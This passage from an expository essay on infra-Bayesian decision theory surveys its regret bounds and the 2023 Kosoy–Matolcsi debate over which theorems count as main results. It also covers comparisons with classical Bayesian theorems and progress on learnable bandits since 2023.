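$$V_h-3(1-\gamma)\,|\mathcal H|\,N^2R,$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of hypotheses, $N$ the largest number of states in any of them, and $R$ the range of the rewards. The player only ever acts on a hypothesis that promises at least $V_h$. While that hypothesis survives, each cycle through its states has to pay what it promised, apart from a limited number of wasted steps. The bound is loose. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to 10 states and rewards from 0 to 3, it keeps the loss below 0.01 only for a player who looks about 90 million rounds ahead.

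This part does belong to the basic learning theory, since it is a regret bound for a simple kind of crisp law, with its own proof. But the bound guarantees little about cooperation. In Gabor's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The only hypothesis certain to be true of another learner is that it may do anything, and under that hypothesis a player can guarantee itself only 1.

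The rest is conjecture. Both players begin by acting on hypotheses under which they can get nearly 3. These soon fail, so the players lower their demands. Some of the hypotheses they try are "passwords", under which the other player will cooperate after a certain sequence of moves for as long as they do too. If both complete a password at the same moment, each sees its hypothesis confirmed and they go on cooperating. Gabor conjectures that two players either end up close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither can gain without the other losing, or one gets its guaranteed minimum and the other responds as well as it can. The second case can happen if one player has far fewer ambitious hypotheses and gives in too early.

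With three players, even the informal argument doesn't lead to efficient outcomes. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets 0. Any other requests give everyone nothing. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, with payoffs of (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone. Kosoy later reviewed the work and still thought it might be an important step, but said the argument for convergence was informal and lacked even a rigorous conjecture.

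## Why there is no agreed list of main theorems

By 2023 Kosoy and Appel had proved dozens of propositions, but readers still couldn't tell which ones mattered. That spring one reader offered money for an account of the main results, which led Kosoy and Matolcsi to publicly disagree about what counts as a result.

### The prize contest

In March 2023 Wentworth, who had argued that an infra-Bayesian agent is just a Bayesian playing a zero-sum game, announced *$500 Bounty/Contest*. He wanted the "major high-level definitions and results" explained in the language of game theory, without the measure theory. Entrants could also say, for each theorem, whether a standard result in game theory already covered it. Wentworth entered his own three-paragraph sketch, so he would pay nobody unless someone improved on it. Others added $980, bringing the pool to $1,480. One contributor soon wrote that they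 now expected the theory to reduce to game theory, after hearing from someone who had looked at it closely that it might not be very insightful.

In April, Matolcsi posted an explanation of infra-Bayesianism without formulas. It covered laws, Murphy and how an agent learns, but in response to the request for major results, he wrote that he didn't know of many. He knew of no strong results yet on the problem that had motivated the theory, guaranteeing good performance in worlds outside the agent's hypotheses. He thought fairly well of the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem, though he hadn't studied it closely. He described infra-Bayesian logic and physicalism as mostly separate fields that, as far as he knew, had produced no actual results.

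Wentworth gave him 75% of the prize money, or $1,110. He called the post the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and said that its main omission was the link between the concepts and the mathematics. He did not count the shortage of major results against it.

Kosoy replied to Matolcsi with a link to a summary of results. This was almost certainly the list in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which she had published a week before his post, because his comments on the numbered items fit it:

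1. There is a dynamically consistent update rule for infradistributions, equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's but stated with convex sets or concave functionals.
2. Causal laws can represent problems like Newcomb's.
3. Laws can express a very large variety of standards that one might want a learner to meet.
4. Infradistributions have various topological, information-theoretic and category-theoretic properties.
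5. An agent can achieve low regret on an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits.

The list leaves out the complete class theorem and the theorem that certain infra-POMDPs are learnable. The second omission is surprising because that theorem is directly relevant to the original problem. Matolcsi had stated it without proof, crediting Kosoy, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

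Matolcsi said he didn't understand the claim about standards for learners. Kosoy's example is agnostic learning, where the learner's shortfall may grow with the distance between the truth and its closest hypothesis. A suitable non-crisp law can express this. One way to build it is to let Murphy replace the hypothesis $\mu$ with any environment $\nu$, but to credit the agent with the distance $D(\nu,\mu)$ between them:

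$$V(\pi)=\min_{\nu}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\pi}[U]+D(\nu,\mu)\big).$$

Suppose the better of two levers pays 0.8 on average under $\mu$, and the true rates differ from those in $\mu$ by at most 0.1. If the distance is the largest such difference, always pulling that lever has value 0.8. An agent with almost no regret on this law then earns at least about $0.8-0.1=0.7$ per pull. The translation is useful because the infra-Bayesian version has a counterpart of a Bayes-optimal policy, while agnostic reinforcement learning has no obvious one.

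### Internal and external results

Matolcsi conceded that he had perhaps been unfair in saying there were no results, and proposed a distinction between internal and external ones. His example was complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. Cauchy's integral formula gives the values of a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function inside a circle in terms of its values on the circle. Matolcsi calls this an internal result because it concerns the theory's own objects. Complex analysis also helps to calculate the area under the bell curve and to prove the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below $n$ as $n/\ln n$. He calls these external results because people wanted to know them before anyone had defined a holomorphic function. Mathematicians needed the internal results to obtain the external ones, which gave everyone else a reason to learn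 the subject.

He classed the update rule, the properties of infradistributions and the bandit bound as internal. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external, since someone who had never heard of infra-Bayesianism might ask what kind of learner ends up one-boxing. Physicalism also addresses an external question, but he wasn't convinced that it answers that question. He cared about the distinction because he thought people overestimated how much the theory had achieved. Some young researchers, for example, had asked him whether it was already feasible to combine several competing scientific theories in one infra-Bayesian model.

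Kosoy agreed in part, but argued that whether a theorem is internal or external depends on the problem one starts from. For someone who cares only about prime numbers, most of complex analysis is internal, but the same theorems are external if complex functions are the natural way to state the original problem. She wants to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and expects infra-Bayesianism to be part of it, so she considers its theorems already somewhat external. She asked when Matolcsi would count a regret bound as external. One could imagine a bound so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would probably be a general intelligence, and she thought it would be odd to call that bound internal. If only direct applications to commercially useful AI counted as external, she was comfortable with having none for a long time. But she argued that Matolcsi could not be using that standard,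 because he accepted the work on Newcomb's problem.

Kosoy and Matolcsi disagreed less about the theorems than about what to call them. Kosoy accepted that the bandit results were useful only as very simple toy models and that infra-Bayesian physicalism had no major results, although she pointed out that the original article contained theorems. Matolcsi accepted that internal results were a necessary first step. Both thought the work on Newcomb's problem was important.

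Kosoy is right that the classification depends on the starting problem. But her argument persuades only people who already expect infra-Bayesianism to be part of a theory of agents, and a newcomer who asks for the main results is usually trying to decide whether to expect that. Her hypothetical regret bound would impress a sceptic because anyone could see the value of an algorithm that does well in a vast range of worlds. The value of the actual bound for linear bandits is less obvious.

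Matolcsi's classification also has a flaw. He called the update rule internal, but economists were looking for a consistent way to update sets of distributions decades before 2020, so the question is external by his own definition. But Gilboa and Schmeidler had already answered it in 1993. To impress an outsider, a theorem therefore has to give a new answer to a question that is older than the framework.

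### The candidates

| Result | What it establishes | Did the question exist before? | Did an older result give most of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Updating never overturns the original plan | Yes | Yes, the 1993 rule |
| Duality theorem | Certain sets of a-measures match certain concave functionals | For credal sets, yes | For credal sets, yes |
| Complete class theorem | Every undominated deterministic policy is best for some infradistribution | Yes | In part, a classical theorem that allows randomised policies |
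| Optimality implies learning | If a countable class of laws is learnable, optimal policies for a prior that includes them all learn it | In its classical form | Yes, with the same proof |
| Learnable infra-POMDPs | Agents can learn finite-state crisp laws without traps | The problem did, but not this measure of success | In part, for games whose state the player sees |
| Translation theorems | Sets of ordinary environments with Nirvana can represent problems like Newcomb's | Yes | No close equivalent that Kosoy knows of |
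| Gelb's theorem | Low regret leads to optimal play in repeated pseudocausal problems | Yes | Only the earlier translation theorems |
| Linear bandit bound | Regret grows like $\sqrt n$ | No | Only for ordinary linear bandits |
| Decision-estimation bounds | One coefficient roughly determines how fast a class can be learned | For classical hypotheses | In part, the classical version |
| Efficient bandit learner | A fast program achieves $\sqrt n$ regret in a special case | No, though speed is a standard concern | Only for ordinary linear bandits |
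| Bridge transform | A definition of which programs the world runs behaves sensibly | Yes | No, but the theorems mostly check the definition |

Most of the theorems fail one of the two tests. The update rule answers an old question, but economists had already found most of the answer. The bandit bounds are new, but few people outside the framework were asking for them. The theorems about Newcomb's problem do best. This fits Kosoy's remark in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that she doesn't see how to get these results or physicalism from rival approaches to non-realizability.

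Kosoy and Appel created the framework to deal with worlds too complex for the agent's hypotheses, and an agent can face that difficulty even when nobody predicts its choices. The theorems with the best claim to answer questions from outside the framework are about prediction, which is a secondary problem, so they are not the agreed main theorems. The theorems about the main problem either give weak guarantees or cover small classes of hypotheses.

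### What plays the part of Savage's theorem?

Students of Bayesian decision theory learn a short list of famous theorems, most of which give people who doubt the Bayesian rule some reason to follow it. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Dutch book arguments show that people whose betting prices break the laws of probability can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 on heads and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 on tails spends 1.20 and receives 1 whichever way the coin lands. By the classical complete class theorem, every undominated policy is optimal for some prior.

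Infra-Bayesianism has counterparts for all three, but it inherited two of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do for maximin what Savage's do for expected utility, and Kosoy and Pathak cite them for that purpose. The counterpart of Dutch books is Walley's theory of lower previsions, which Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, explains is designed around coherence and avoiding sure loss. For the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, an agent will pay up to 0.30 for the ticket on heads and 0.55 for the ticket on tails, or 0.85 for the pair, which is certain to pay 1. It will sell them for no less than 0.45 and 0.70, or 1.15 together. Nobody can make a certain profit from the agent at either pair of prices.

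The third counterpart is Appel and Kosoy's own complete class theorem, but it constructs a belief to fit whichever policy one wants to defend. None of the three counterparts gives a reason to prefer infra-Bayesianism to other theories that use sets of distributions.

Kosoy doesn't think such theorems should be central anyway. She regards Savage's theorem as evidence for expected utility, but doubts that anything could prove a decision rule philosophically correct. She finds better evidence in the body of work that expected utility supports, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She recommends building a theory from plausible assumptions and then asking whether it is rich, connects with other fields, explains things and is useful in practice, so no single theorem has to justify the whole theory.

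She justifies worst-case reasoning with the guarantee that, if the world obeys a law, an agent with low regret earns nearly as much as any policy could secure under that law. This guarantee is the natural replacement for Savage's theorem, but it follows directly from the definition of regret. It is informative only alongside a second theorem showing that an agent can keep its regret low on a class of laws rich enough to describe the real world. The existing theorems cover bandits, episodes that start afresh, or finite-state laws without traps. A theorem for a much richer class, with a practical algorithm, would be an obvious choice for the subject's main theorem, but nobody has proved one.

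### Testing the other explanations

Besides the missing theorem, the small number of researchers may help explain why there is no agreed list. Matolcsi wrote in early 2023 that basically two people had worked on the theory for a few years, and he thought their output impressive for so small a team. He also reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the 2020 posts.

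In a larger field, textbooks and later papers establish which theorems are central by using some and leaving out others. Appel started a "living textbook" and wrote exercises from which readers could rebuild much of the theory, but held the exercises back because few people had worked through them and given feedback. The shortage of people explains why nobody had sorted the theorems this way, but not why Kosoy and Matolcsi, who had discussed the theory together for months, classified the same bandit theorem differently.

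Changes in definitions and notation have made it harder for outsiders to identify the main theorems. Diffractor (Alex Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy now advise newcomers against starting with the 2020 posts, though they note that these contain some results found nowhere else. In 2021 Appel called the post with the translation theorems "somewhat embarrassing" and attributed its many technical conditions and hacks to having written it too early, but thought that the posts on infradistributions themselves had held up well.

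"Belief functions" are now called "laws", and "imprecise" bandits are now called "robust" bandits. The claim that the theory handles Newcomb's problem exists in at least three versions. One uses an infinitely good Nirvana, another uses a Nirvana worth 1 at every step, and a third uses probabilities that vanish. Each version has its own conditions, so anyone who wants to cite the theorem has to choose among them. The update rule and the duality theorem have changed little, but that hasn't made them central, and Matolcsi, who knew the update rule well, still called it internal.

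A more important reason is that nobody knows which kind of infradistribution the final theory will use. Kosoy's algorithm for linear bandits needs affine credal sets, which are a narrower class than crisp beliefs. The learnability theorem for infra-POMDPs covers all crisp beliefs but gives no rate, and Gelb's theorem on Newcomb's problem uses cohomogeneous ones. Kosoy has said that physicalism seems to work better with cohomogeneous beliefs, while in the logic, cohomogeneous beliefs make conjunction continuous and affine ones might allow efficient algorithms. She thought some synthesis might be possible but didn't know of one. Until someone finds one, a theorem proved for one class could turn out to be about objects the final theory doesn't use, so even someone who accepts the whole programme has good reason to hesitate before calling it central.

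Readers from different fields discount different theorems because they recognise different ideas from older work, such as the update rule for economists and lower expectations for statisticians. Aryal and colleagues point to robust Markov decision processes, which two groups studied in 2005. In these, an agent plans against the worst transition probabilities in a set. Aryal and colleagues think infra-Bayesianism differs mainly in how it represents and updates uncertainty, since robust models usually assume an environment that doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

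Kosoy grants much of this, and accepts that one can recast the theory as a zero-sum game against Murphy. The overlap also runs in the other direction, because she regards some other decision rules as special cases of infra-Bayesianism. One is Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of several parties' utilities. For two parties with positive utilities $x$ and $y$,

$$\sqrt{xy}=\min_{\lambda>0}\tfrac12\Big(\lambda x+\frac{y}{\lambda}\Big),$$

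so maximising the product amounts to maximising a worst case over weighted sums. With $x=0.4$ and $y=0.9$, both sides equal 0.6, and the minimum is at $\lambda=1.5$. (The scale factors here have no upper limit, so the usual definition of an infradistribution needs some relaxing.) Connections of this kind make the framework look more useful as a common language, but they don't single out one theorem as its main achievement.

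The programme's aim also leaves room for disagreement, because there is no standard problem whose solution would establish a theory of agents. Number theorists, by contrast, knew what a proof of the prime number theorem would have to show. Kosoy compares a theory of agents with thermodynamics, whose concepts of heat, work and entropy help an engineer reason better about engines even without calculating anything.

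Matolcsi doubts that the comparison fits minds, and asks whether the British generals could have predicted Napoleon any better if they had understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. He expects the first transformative AI to be a mass of heuristics, as people are, and too far from any ideal model for that difference to matter. A reader who agrees with him will think none of the theorems very important, however good the mathematics is.

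Kosoy's agenda does set some tests, though. One is to find a prior that favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough to model the real world. It should also be feasible to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis and, leaving traps aside, to learn with a good regret bound. This test is precise enough that people could recognise a solution, but no theorem has met it. The lack of such a theorem and the open choice among classes of belief seem to best explain why there is no agreed list. The shortage of researchers and the changing notation explain why sorting the existing results has been slow and hard.

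### Work since 2023

Matolcsi ended a critical review in February 2023 by hoping that, in a year or two, someone would report satisfactory answers to questions about agents that are part of their world, better performance guarantees in general environments, and a form of physicalism without the monotonicity principle. Progress since then has been uneven. Gelb's theorem connects Newcomb's problem with regret more cleanly than the 2020 work did. Ogren's version of physicalism avoids monotonicity but has drawbacks. No guarantee for general environments has yet resolved Matolcsi's original complaint.

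Progress on Kosoy's own plans is easier to measure. In April 2023 she listed four next steps for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning:

| Step proposed in 2023 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Extend the bandit results to full reinforcement learning | Appel and Kosoy proved a bound for episodic infra-MDPs in 2025 |
| Find a general measure of how hard a class is to learn | *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* supplied one, which Kosoy considers better than the one she had asked for |
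| Study how much computation learning takes | Kosoy and Pathak gave a first answer in 2026 |
| Study bandits with non-crisp beliefs | No comparable theorem yet |

The computational result is the newest candidate for the list. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. The planes these equations define must not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes. Under these conditions, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

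A simpler version of the learner shows the idea. It plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes, which leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt n$. It also maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has learned to expect. Among these, it looks for the arm with the best worst case. If a block's average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. This happens only about $\log n$ times and wastes at most $n$ rounds each time. In all other blocks the learner loses about $1/\sqrt n$ per round, so its total regret is, up to logarithms,

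$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $n=T^{2/3}$. Kosoy and Pathak improve this to $\sqrt T$. They also prove that several small generalisations of the setting are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for those is very unlikely to exist.

Whether this theorem is external is debatable, but it comes closer than the 2024 bandit bound. Kosoy and Pathak present their setting as an alternative to agnostic learning, which is often intractable, and they ask a standard question about running time. They also compare it with work on "smoothed" adversaries, who must choose from a known credal set of sufficiently spread-out distributions, whereas their learner has to discover the credal set. Their measure of success still belongs to the framework, though, because they compare the learner with what the true hypothesis guarantees. Most neighbouring theories compare a learner with the best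 action for the true environment or the best fixed action in hindsight.

Work since 2023 has added more candidates for the main theorems, but there is still no agreement on which is central. It has also shifted the emphasis from properties of infradistributions to how quickly and efficiently agents can learn.

### How readers and authors have judged the theory

Much of the early praise came from readers who found the theory hard to follow. One called the 2020 sequence their favourite work of that year on the foundations of agency, while admitting to saying so "without actually understanding it". This reader liked the idea of hypotheses that describe a pattern in some small part of the world, but objected that the agent still has to consider every possible hypothesis and find a worst case over everything, which no physical agent can do. In a later note on the sequence, Appel still endorsed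 it as "a continually fruitful line of research" and expected to be able to explain many of the follow-up posts better from scratch.

Matolcsi, the most detailed critic, studied the framework for more than three months and then advised newcomers to pick a problem that interested them and try to build their own framework before reading about this one. He credited Kosoy with interesting ideas and real progress, but thought the main argument for her approach was still her hunch that it would work. He believed she would agree that there was no strong evidence for it yet, although she considered it the best approach available. He did think the framework might offer real insight into non-realizability and Newcomb's problem.

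People working on the theory have since described its results modestly. Kosoy wrote in 2024 that she had "only scratched the surface" of learning theory with imprecise probability, and she and Pathak described their 2026 result as a small step. Aryal and colleagues, who came to the subject as outsiders, called the existing work mostly theoretical. They summarised it by topic (update rules, dynamic consistency, learnability and regret) and did not single out a main theorem.
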